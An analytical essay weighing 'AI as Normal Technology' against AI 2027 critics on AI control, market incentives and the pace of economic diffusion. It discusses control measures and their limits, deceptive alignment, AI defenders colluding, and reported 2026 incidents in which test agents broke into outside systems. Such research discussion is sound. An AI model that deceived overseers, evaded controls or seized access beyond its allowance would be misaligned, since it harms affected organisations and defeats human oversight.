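The empirical claim is that people can withhold power from capable systems, whether or not they do. It would be false if AI systems repeatedly got around well-designed restrictions. If companies repeatedly left out restrictions that they knew how to build, that would not refute the claim, but it would refute a forecast that companies *will* withhold power.

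The norm is that people should withhold power from AI systems. Facts can't refute a norm directly, but they can show the disadvantages of following it. An AI agent that has to ask before it spends money gets less work done, and a firm that drops this restriction may overtake one that keeps it. If restrictions deprived firms of most of the benefit of AI, fewer people would accept the norm.

### Whether "more intelligent than a human" means anything

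Narayanan and Kapoor separate intelligence from power, and they also argue that intelligence isn't well defined, especially as a comparison between species, and can't be measured on a single scale. They say there is no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who act with its help.

The AI Futures Project answers with a parody from *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a half-serious 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues. The paper applies the same reasoning to size and concludes that no machine could ever be larger than a human. It objects that someone has to decide whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, and whether to compare heights, weights or volumes. By weight, a hot-air balloon might have a negative size. The paper also argues that a person standing on a train is larger than the train alone, so the machine never overtakes the person who uses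 it. Yet everyone knows that a jumbo jet is larger than a human, and the AI 2027 team thinks intelligence works the same way. Whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein may have no answer, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and nobody could predict much about either Mozart or the shrew without knowing that.

The parody shows that a vague word can still support a clear comparison at the extremes. It is less effective against the diagram, because Narayanan and Kapoor restate the worry in terms of capability and power and answer it in those terms. The AI 2027 team isn't sure that the dispute over the word is a crux.

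The joke about the train is a more damaging objection. A person and a train together are larger than the train alone, but this doesn't tell us who is driving. To stay in control when working with an AI, a person has to contribute something that the AI lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess she can do little better than accept the AI's move. They regard chess as unusual, because few real tasks depend on very fast calculation. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole. The premise that people have something to contribute is therefore partly empirical. If auditors and security engineers found that they could only defer to AI, as chess players do, the case for easy control would lose much of its support.

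The AI 2027 team adds that AI might not need to exceed the brightest humans. A developer could copy a system as capable as Einstein or Machiavelli as often as it liked, and each copy could work many times faster than a person. Narayanan and Kapoor compare one AI with one assisted person, which doesn't account for the number of copies.

### The tools

Narayanan and Kapoor say that most discussions of control concentrate on two extremes. One is to align the model and let it make safety decisions. They object that a model often lacks the context to judge whether a request is harmful. For instance, a model that writes a persuasive email can't tell whether a marketing team or a fraudster will send it. Giving the model access to the user's personal data could help it judge, but would also give an attacker more to steal. The other extreme is to have a person approve every action. This is so slow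 that either the person starts approving everything without looking or a less careful competitor wins.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists many methods between the two, mostly from older branches of engineering. Suppose that a company wants an AI agent to pay its invoices:

- *Auditing* means testing the agent before it starts work, and again at intervals, to see whether it pays the right people.
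- *Monitoring* means watching the payments as they happen, so that staff can step in when something looks unusual.
- *Least privilege* means giving the agent access to one account with a spending limit, and to nothing else it doesn't need.
- A *fail-safe* makes the agent stop paying when it malfunctions, and a *circuit breaker* stops it when total payments pass a set amount.

The company could also delay each payment by a day so that staff can reverse it. Least privilege is the clearest example of withholding power. Monitoring and circuit breakers let the company take back power it has already given the agent, so they work only if somebody notices the problem in time and the agent can't switch them off. All of these methods can work even if the agent's goals differ from the company's. Financial regulators already use circuit breakers, and introduced new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010,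 a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part.

Laws give companies a reason to pay for these controls. Liability makes a company pay for the harm its product causes. Sector regulation leaves AI in aircraft to the aviation regulator and AI in medicine to the medical one, so each can apply the standards it already enforces. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers and the firms that deploy AI should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents, with regulation filling the gaps. They also acknowledge that liability has limits, because it can be hard to show what caused a harm and the fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products.

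The authors wrote in 2025 that keeping control of AI requires no technical breakthroughs. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls this "deeply wrong". The authors' list of methods supports the narrower point that engineers have many to start from, but it doesn't show that these methods will work on agents that, unlike invoices and share-trading programs, search for ways around them.

### Whether markets reward control

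Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will be the main reason companies keep AI under control. They argue that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. This forecast belongs to the protective belt.

"AI as Normal Technology" takes its main evidence from the history of self-driving cars up to April 2025. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution and published safety data voluntarily, had the best safety record and led the market. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes, lost its licence and was due to close that year. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, which critics often accused of using its customers as test subjects, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but the paper leaves open how much its attitude to safety would harm the company.

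Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety made self-driving car companies commercially successful. That is plausible for Cruise, but it fell behind Waymo largely because it lost its licence, and only a regulator can take a licence away. They call the role of regulation "small but helpful". Cruise's case suggests that it was larger, and four companies in one industry can't show what the market would have done without regulation. Their older examples also suggest that regulation mattered more than they say. Garment makers, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mining companies all competed by neglecting safety while other people suffered the harm, and they stopped when regulation made them pay for it.

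Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample to their own argument. The algorithms that choose what users see are a kind of AI, and TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely on them more heavily. Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies arguably neglected safety, the market arguably failed to align their revenue with the public good, and regulators acted slowly. They give two reasons why social media differs from transport. First, when a car crashes, investigators can usually trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still dispute what social media has done to its users. Second, transport has had more than a century to develop safety standards, and in the early decades of the car, people didn't consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

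Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. This leads to a prediction, so it doesn't fit every outcome. Markets should punish an AI agent that loses its customers' money, because each customer can see the loss and knows who caused it. They should do little about a chatbot that makes many people slightly lonelier, or about harm to people who aren't customers and so have no business to take elsewhere.

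### Whether systems earn their responsibilities

Narayanan and Kapoor's second forecast is that a system will have to prove itself in minor tasks long before any organisation lets it make consequential decisions. They discuss the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more. In practice, they say, a robot sent to get paperclips "as quickly as possible" would first break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

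The AI Futures Project replies that this describes the most careful organisations, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. In July 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and post violent abuse for hours. X briefly took it down and restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The episode counts against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, even though they could fairly answer that a chatbot on a social network doesn't hold a consequential role. Grok failed an easy test in public, and neither its owner nor its users demanded much proof of reliability before it was back in use.

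A system that behaves well in minor roles because it is waiting for a major one poses a harder problem. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, because developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to catch it. A record of good behaviour is useful evidence only if the system is honest, so promotion by merit works only if developers can tell honest systems from deceptive ones.

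Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. Factory work has already changed this way, from mostly manual jobs before the Industrial Revolution to many jobs that involve monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and checking quality. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend more time specifying what they want from AI, because it is hard to describe a task without ambiguity, as anyone who has outsourced software knows. Some companies will be tempted to remove these human steps to save money. Narayanan and Kapoor think the extra risk will deter them, so this forecast depends on the one about markets.

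### The military exclusion

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay leaves out military AI, which affects its argument about control more than any other part. Armed forces exist to use power, work in secret, and face rivals who may not wait for a system to prove itself. An army at war is therefore the institution most likely to have a reason to give a capable system power early.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that countries have no obvious reason to race each other in deploying unsafe civilian AI, because accidents would mostly harm their own people. It cites nuclear power as a precedent, since countries did not race to build unsafe reactors and fear of accidents held the industry back. But countries did race to build nuclear weapons, and the paper excludes military AI, the part of AI that most resembles them.

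The AI 2027 team welcomes Narayanan and Kapoor's honesty about excluding military AI but says that nobody can dismiss an arms race while leaving out the military. The team also doubts that the civilian and military sectors are separate. American forces depend on models from civilian companies, and in 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. A government that needs these companies for defence may hesitate to regulate them. This objection is strong because it concerns the civilian regulation that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. They have since named military AI as one of the specific risks that need investment in defences, but that doesn't explain how anyone would control it.

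### Resilience under two possible futures

Narayanan and Kapoor sort their resilience policies by whether they would still help if superintelligence turned out to be possible. Some would, such as protecting the free press and whistleblowers, hiring technical experts into government, and requiring companies to report harmful incidents. Open models, competition, making AI widely available for defence, and having several regulators instead of one might not, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend these only with readiness to change course.

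"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation, the attempt to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. If many products rely on one model, a flaw in it exposes all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The paper also argues that nonproliferation gives a few developers and their systems more autonomy, access and resources. By the paper's definition, this gives them more power, so a policy meant to prevent a dangerous AI could help to create one.

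The AI Futures Project doubts that wide distribution makes a government better at responding to a shock. The team points out that a government could tighten sanctions on a terrorist group more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Spreading AI widely makes a single failure less damaging, but it also makes it harder for a government to restrict AI quickly, which "readiness to change course" requires. For example, no government can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

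The two sides also disagree about how much uncertainty should count. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the speculative risk of catastrophic misalignment with the risk of nuclear war, which they think further observations are unlikely to settle. The AI 2027 team answers that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16%, and a quarter were above 40%. The team also recalls that in early March 2020 some people thought a global pandemic was too uncertain to worry about, because nobody had proved that the new coronavirus would spread as well elsewhere as in Wuhan. The comparison shows that a risk can deserve preparation while experts still dispute whether it exists, though not that misalignment will be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept that preparation can be justified this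 early, since they list policies for any future.

### Control without alignment

The AI 2027 team agrees that control belongs in any safety plan. In its scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But the team objects that control suits an early period, when AI is roughly as capable as people, and will fail against much more capable systems.

The team borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided the world's attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password protects people from everyone else, but nothing protects them from Mossad. Ordinary cybersecurity works because attackers spend limited resources on each victim, and because defenders know that some of their tools, such as spam filters, won't work against them. Intelligence agencies can't assume this about their staff,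 so in addition to using passwords and access controls, they put a great deal of effort into finding out whether their officers are loyal, which is their version of alignment.

The same reasoning applies to the proposal to defend against AI with AI. If the system guarding a network is as misaligned as the system attacking it, the two might cooperate. In one branch of AI 2027, American and Chinese systems that are supposed to defend their countries against each other make a deal.

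The comparison with Mossad partly assumes its conclusion. Mossad is dangerous because a state gives it money, staff, equipment and legal cover. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, it has power as well as skill, and they are asking how an AI would get that power. But this reply doesn't answer the example of the disloyal officer, who starts with the access her job requires and uses it to get more. Companies want AI agents to do useful work, so they will give the agents some access too. Whether restrictions can stop the agents from extending that access is an empirical question.

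### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests, and The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* later put the number at four.

Narayanan and Kapoor's May reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute is about people who deliberately misuse AI, so it doesn't cover developers who lose control of their own agents. They addressed that problem in September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a long essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

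The incidents most directly contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, in their September 2025 guide, that benefits and risks are realised "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", at least on the ordinary meaning of those words. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company was evaluating the models, and the one that did most of the damage was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. OpenAI mentions this to show that its products were not involved, but it also means that a developer may run its newest capabilities with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products.

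A defender could save the sentence by counting a test with a path to outside systems as a kind of deployment. On its own this would be ad hoc, but it suggests a more general claim that harm depends on the access a system gets, whether or not the developer has released it. An unreleased model with a route to the internet should then be about as dangerous as a released one, and a released model with no access to anything should do little harm. Researchers could check both predictions against incident records. The repair would also change the policy advice, since regulators who concentrate on how customers use AI would have to inspect developers' tests as well.

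Narayanan and Kapoor did not attempt this repair. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity because they had given too little weight to how uneven its abilities were. In Lakatos's terms, these are candid changes to the protective belt.

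OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid an embarrassing break-in, yet the authors conclude that it left out known methods that would have prevented it. This weakens their forecast that markets will encourage AI companies to take safety seriously. Much of the immediate harm fell on Hugging Face, an outsider, so the incident more closely resembles their account of market failure in older industries, where companies neglected safety and other people suffered for it. They now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

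The claim that people *can* withhold power holds up better. Many cybersecurity practitioners blamed the incidents on missing basic precautions, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. If they are right, nobody has yet seen agents defeat a well-built system of control. This calls for some caution, because OpenAI says it investigated why its "existing safeguards failed", so it had some in place. Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on how much better the missing precautions would have been.

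They also no longer describe control as a matter of applying old methods. In the AI as Normal Technology essay, they write that security for AI agents is not a solved problem and will keep pace with capability only if companies and governments invest in research, usable tools and organisational change. This brings them closer to the critics who said control would need technical advances, though they still think an extra dollar does more good in control than in alignment. In 2025 they predicted that market forces would turn more human work into AI control. They now argue that control *should* become a job, which suggests they are less willing to wait for the market to create it.

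### What the warning showed

Narayanan and Kapoor claim one success, that the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, dangerous behaviour becomes visible while the systems are still far from doing serious harm. The agents left obvious traces, and the public learned of them and reacted fiercely to fairly small damage.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, drew the opposite lesson from the same facts. The Nation quotes her view that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that future groups of agents will hide their actions better, or that companies will hide the problem, so there may not be another warning this clear.

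Both readings fit what happened in July, because both sides agree that the agents were bad at hiding. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, each rise in capability should bring further incidents that investigators discover soon and that do limited harm. If Cotra is right, investigators should start to find incidents long after they began, or only by accident. The record so far is mixed. The Nation reports that OpenAI acknowledged a break-in at a German wiki only after Reuters had reported it, and that outside security researchers alleged attacks on more than two dozen further sites. This shows that outsiders can find what a company hasn't announced, but also that the first announcement left a good deal out.

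### Pauses and outside reviews

The reaction to the incidents is better evidence about institutions than the incidents themselves. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. It also brought in independent researchers, whose report was much more detailed than its own. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, also notes that Anthropic paused some of its AI training. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes a new Nvidia-led alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations that promised to share open tools for protecting software and AI agents.

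The origin of that alliance supports Narayanan and Kapoor on one point. They warned in 2025 that restrictions on what models can do might keep defenders from using them. This happened to Hugging Face during a real attack, when it could not use the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic to defend itself and turned to Chinese models instead. Companies imposed those restrictions, but a government that limited access to such models would create the same difficulty unless it made exceptions for defenders.

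The pauses and reviews are weaker evidence for institutional control. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires institutions that can make a company change when it would prefer not to. A company that pauses its own training can resume when it likes, and one that invites investigators can decide what they see. These steps do show that public anger and reputational damage can slow a developer down, which is one of the mechanisms Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. But the companies acted after the harm, and a system of control has to work before it. Narayanan and Kapoor call it an open question whether companies will meaningfully change their behaviour, and say the answer will test how useful their framework is.

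Compulsory rules for developers' tests would be stronger evidence, and the authors' principles allow them. The May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute reply calls a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet seen, restricts people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses the normal process of making law. A law requiring developers to isolate and monitor agents under test would do none of these things. The harm has happened, the developers were responsible for the tests, and a legislature could pass the law in the usual way. The law would regulate development, which the authors mostly wanted to leave alone, but it would be an ordinary safety regulation of the kind they favour in every other industry.

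It would also test their empirical claim more fairly than the events of July 2026 did. As long as developers leave out known precautions, people can blame each new break-in on negligence, and nobody learns whether the precautions would have worked. If agents escaped from a test in which the developer had isolated them, limited their access and watched them throughout, the escape would be much harder to explain, because a capable system would have gained power that people had competently tried to withhold.

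## How fast AI spreads through the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because people, firms and institutions adapt slowly. The forecast is about economic effects, such as a large rise in output per hour of work, not about how many people have tried a chatbot. Much of the disagreement over the speed of AI comes from treating one as evidence of the other.

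### A speed limit at each stage

Narayanan's slides divide the path from a new method to a changed economy into four stages: invention, innovation, early adoption and adaptation. He and Kapoor think each stage has its own speed limit.

The limit at the invention stage is herding, researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas struggle more to break through in fields that publish more papers. The number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on this limit least, because they say effects will be slow however quickly methods improve.

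Innovation is slow because developers have to turn a model that sometimes does a task into a product that does it dependably. Narayanan and Kapoor call this difference the *capability-reliability gap*. They also point out that organisations leave much of what they know unwritten, so developers may have to learn the work of each industry, and sometimes each company, separately. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It argues that self-driving cars took two decades because AI needed far more examples than a person does, and that future systems may need fewer. This is a good reply, because a system that learned as efficiently as a new employee could pick up a company's unwritten knowledge by working there. This limit therefore depends more on a weakness of present AI than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, although a company could still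 refuse to give the system access.

Early adoption takes time because people have to find out what a product is good for, change their habits and learn to avoid its risks. The best evidence for this comes from a survey of nearly 14,000 American workers, described in Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Some workers use AI for many more tasks than others who do similar work, and age, education and sex explain little of the difference. Experience explains more, since people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, reaches a similar conclusion from decades of sociological research. Most people wait until early adopters have shown them that a tool is useful, and then keep it only if it works for them. But if the need to learn is holding people back, they should use AI for more tasks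 as they gain experience, as the survey's authors expect.

Adaptation means changing organisations, laws and norms, which usually requires many people to act together. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see that the delay is harmful. They think individual habits change slowly but predictably, while institutional reform is much more uncertain.

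The stages also slow each other down. Developers improve a product by watching people use it, but many people wait until it has improved to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor say this loop took several decades for electricity, computers and the internet.

### Electricity in factories

The main precedent in "AI as Normal Technology" is factory electrification, as described by the economist Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, electric generators were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

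In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Owners had to place machines where the shafts could reach them. Installing an electric motor therefore saved little until owners rearranged their buildings around production lines. They then needed new ways of organising and controlling the work, which they could work out only by experiment. Workers in the new factories had more autonomy, so owners also changed how they hired and trained them.

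Most of the delay comes after firms buy a new technology, while they reorganise to use it. A survey in 1905 might have found electric motors in a great many factories without showing that almost none had reorganised. The normal technology view therefore implies a period in which many firms use AI but few produce much more with it, so a high adoption rate alone can't refute the view.

Electrification is weaker evidence about how long that period will last. Part of the forty years went into building power stations and wiring factories, while AI reaches offices over connections they already have. A worker can also try a new way of using AI in an afternoon, whereas a factory owner had to move machines to test a new layout.

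### Why the surveys disagree

Estimates of how widely American businesses use AI vary greatly. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) compared three surveys from late 2025. TechInformed reported that about 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

An invented town shows how such figures can all be right. It has nine shops with five employees each and a factory with 155, or 200 workers in all. Only the factory uses AI, and only the ten people in its accounts office use it, for two hours of a 40-hour week.

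- One firm in ten has adopted AI, or 10%.
- The factory employs 155 of the 200 workers, so 78% work at a firm that has adopted it.
- Ten workers use it, or 5%.
- They use it for 20 of the town's 8,000 weekly hours of work, or 0.25%.

A newspaper could report any of these as the rate of AI adoption. The last comes closest to *intensity of use*, meaning how many hours people use AI and for which tasks, and it is the one Narayanan and Kapoor care about most.

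Surveys also differ in whom they ask. A manager may not know that her staff use chatbots, and an employee may say he uses AI because it sounds modern. Wording matters at least as much. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes had risen by 3.9 percentage points in a year, to somewhat under 10%. When the bureau began asking about use in any business function, the share was about 18%. Dror Poleg, who tracks the series, attributes the jump to the new definition and warns against reading it as a burst of adoption.

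### From 40% of adults to less than one point of productivity

The Knight essay's main example comes from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). The economists surveyed about 5,000 working-age Americans in August 2024 and found that roughly 40% used generative AI, which produces text, images or other material on request. Narayanan and Kapoor stress a less famous result from the same paper, that AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours.

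The range is wide because workers answered in broad categories. They reported how many days they had used AI in the past week, and whether they had used it on those days for up to 15 minutes, up to an hour, or longer. Someone who uses AI for ten minutes on two days of a 40-hour week counts as a user in the headline figure, but she has used it for less than 1% of her working time.

To get from hours to productivity, Bick and colleagues needed to assume how much faster people work with AI. They took 25%, the median result of five randomised experiments. If *h* is the share of work hours that AI assists and *g* is the gain during those hours, the gain for the whole economy is roughly *h* × *g*:

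- Low estimate: 0.5% × 0.25 = 0.125%
- High estimate: 3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%

These are one-off rises in output per hour. Bick and colleagues put them at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points and advise caution, because a gain measured in a small experiment may not appear elsewhere.

The example shows how a large number of users can have a small effect, but it somewhat exaggerates the contrast. The 40% includes people who use AI only at home and people without jobs, while the hours cover only paid work. Only 28% of workers used AI for their jobs, and 11% used it every day. Later estimates of the hours are also higher. A revised version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* estimates that AI assisted between 1% and 5% of work hours in late 2024, and the economists' quarterly tracker starts at 4.1%, above the top of the range in the Knight essay. The point about intensity still holds, but Narayanan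 and Kapoor based it on an estimate that now looks low.

### Deployment, diffusion and the "100 million users" chart

Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who call AI's spread unprecedented usually confuse deployment with diffusion. Measuring diffusion requires knowing how many people use a capability, for how long, and for what.

Their favourite example of the confusion is a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far faster than other well-known services. They object to the choice of services. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were of little use until a person's friends had joined, so they were bound to start slowly. Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix required a subscription and began with few films. The chart also leaves out apps that grew as fast or faster, such as Pokémon Go and Threads, which turned out to be fairly unsuccessful.

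Narayanan and Kapoor's main criticism of the chart of ChatGPT's early user growth is that it stops after two months, when curious people have tried the product but nobody has had time to reorganise work around it. They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million.

They are right about the chart. A product can attract many users and then lose them, and its first two months are almost no guide to the later stages. Their remark about the following year is less convincing, since doubling in a year is still quick and new people kept trying the product. In Bick and colleagues' survey, 62% of working-age Americans used generative AI by the spring of 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The internet took about seven years from its commercial opening to reach 60%.

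About 28% of workers used generative AI for their jobs two years after ChatGPT's release, and 25% used a personal computer at work three years after IBM released its PC. In the revised paper, Bick and colleagues conclude that AI has spread at work about as fast as the PC did, and that its lead over earlier technologies comes from use outside work. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast where it most needs evidence, because they expect the delay to occur in workplaces.

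The AI Futures Project replied to the Knight essay in 2025 that AI appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever. It argued that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon changed retailing, and a White House aide who asked a chatbot how to set tariffs would need only one session. The team expects hours of use to rise quickly anyway. It suggests that the simplest measure of how much AI matters to people is how much they will pay for it, and says that this amount is growing historically fast.

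The tariff example shows that an average can miss the effects of a few influential adopters. In the AI 2027 scenario, the adopters who matter most are the AI laboratories, the government and the armed forces, and they could change the world even if most offices changed very little. But Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is about the economy, which grows when a great many people produce more, so the average is the right measure for it.

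### The surveys up to late 2026

Bick and colleagues have repeated their survey every quarter, and their totals appear in three data series. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026) covers all working-age adults, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) covers use at work, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) covers the hours that workers think AI saved them. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* adds the share of work hours that AI assists. The starting figures are higher than those in the 2024 paper because the economists later revised their estimates.

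| Measure (US, ages 18 to 64) | Second half of 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for their job last week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours that AI assists | about 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved, by workers' own estimate | 1.4% | 2.2% |

All five figures have risen. Assisted hours have grown proportionally faster than the number of users, so the average user is using AI more. This is evidence against the view that most people will try AI but remain casual users. AI still assists with less than a tenth of work hours.

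In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who perform them. Equitable Growth calls this adoption widespread but shallow. In the occupations that use AI most, nearly everybody uses it for something, but different people use it for different parts of the job. If employers had reorganised the work, one might expect some task to have passed to AI across a whole occupation, but none has.

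Surveys of daily use are harder to reconcile. In Bick and colleagues' survey, the share of people using AI at work every day barely moved, from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% a year later, according to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*. The research organisation NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2025) shows a jump from 15% to 22% between April and August 2025. Gallup's February 2026 survey of more than 23,000 employees found 13%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) implies a figure close to Gallup's. It reports that 24% of workers who use AI for their jobs had used it every day of the past week, so if 45% of workers use AI for their jobs, daily users would make up about 11% of the workforce. NORC's figure is therefore probably too high, or its question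 measured something broader.

Mint's article appeared in late 2025, when several measures had stalled or fallen. One survey showed use at work dropping from 46% to 37% in three months, and the Census rate had slipped among large companies. These declines did not show that AI had reached its natural limit. Use rose again in each of the next two quarters of Bick and colleagues' survey, and a few flat months are poor evidence about a forecast that covers decades.

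Firms adopt AI more slowly than their employees do. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, compared with 37% of firms with at least 250 employees. The rate did not change significantly among firms with fewer than 20 employees, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the same survey, reports that 57% of the firms with AI use it in three or fewer business functions.

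Even among businesses that are enthusiastic about AI, most seem not to reorganise around it. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small businesses that had completed its training programme. These businesses are hardly typical, since 86% used AI, but only 18% of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

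One result from 2026 fits the normal technology view less well. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20% of 1,106 employed adults surveyed said AI now handles at least one task they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. These workers made a small adaptation, changing who does the work, without waiting for a reorganisation. The survey doesn't establish how large the tasks were.

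### Profits, revenue and productivity

Between November 2025 and January 2026, economists from four countries surveyed senior executives at about 6,000 firms on the effects of AI. The Japanese news site @IT summarised the results in *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The average effect was a 0.29% gain in sales per employee. For 2026 to 2028, the executives expected an average gain of 1.4%, or 2.3% in the United States, though 60% expected none.

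American workers at that time believed AI was saving them about 2% of their hours, several times the gain their employers could see. Workers may overestimate the savings, keep the saved time for themselves, or spend it on work that adds little to sales. If AI spreads as electricity did, a gap like this should appear, because a clerk who finishes a report an hour early adds nothing to output until somebody changes what she does next. But the same gap would appear if workers simply overestimated their savings, so the figures don't confirm the comparison with electricity.

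The AI Futures Project prefers to use revenue as its measure. AI companies were taking in about $50 billion a year in late 2025, according to Mint. JPMorgan Chase calculated that they would need around $650 billion a year to justify what technology companies plan to spend on data centres and other infrastructure by 2030. Investors are therefore betting that revenue will grow roughly thirteenfold within a few years.

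Fast-growing revenue is better evidence than a count of users, because people seldom keep paying for something they have stopped using. But revenue only measures spending, and a company may spend heavily on AI for several years before it learns whether the money was well spent, as factory owners did with electric motors. Still, if revenue approached $650 billion by 2030, it would be very hard to keep describing AI use as shallow.

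Official productivity statistics would be stronger evidence, but AI's effect is probably still too small to stand out in them. The share of work hours that workers say they save has grown by about half a percentage point a year. Even if firms turned every saved hour into output, other year-to-year changes in productivity could easily hide a gain of that size. The economists who ran the survey gave a similar warning in the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, and a 2026 FRED Blog post still put any visible effect in the future.

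Better models alone wouldn't change this quickly. AI now assists 6.3% of work hours. Suppose a new model did all of that work instantly, and people spent the freed time on the rest of their jobs. The same output would take 93.7% of the hours, so output per hour would be 1 ÷ 0.937 times its current level, an increase of about 6.7%. That would be a very good year for the economy, but the gain would happen only once. Further gains would require people to use AI for work they now do without it. A model that good would encourage them to do so, and the dispute is over how fast they would.

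### A curve for firms

The use of a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve. It grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts adopt it. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) rises by a constant amount *r* each year, where *p* is the share of firms using AI.

At 10% adoption, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is 1/9, and at 90% it is 9, which is 81 times as large. The time from 10% to 90% is therefore ln 81 ÷ *r*, or about 4.39 ÷ *r*.

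On the Census Bureau's new question, the share of firms using AI was about 18% at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve, and 19.8% on 3 May 2026, according to Digital Watch. The calculation for those four months goes as follows:

- At 18%, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is 0.2195, and at 19.8% it is 0.2469.
- The natural logarithm of 0.2469 ÷ 0.2195 is about 0.118.
- Four months is a third of a year, so *r* is about 0.118 × 3, or 0.35 a year.
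- The time from 10% to 90% is 4.39 ÷ 0.35, or about 12.5 years.

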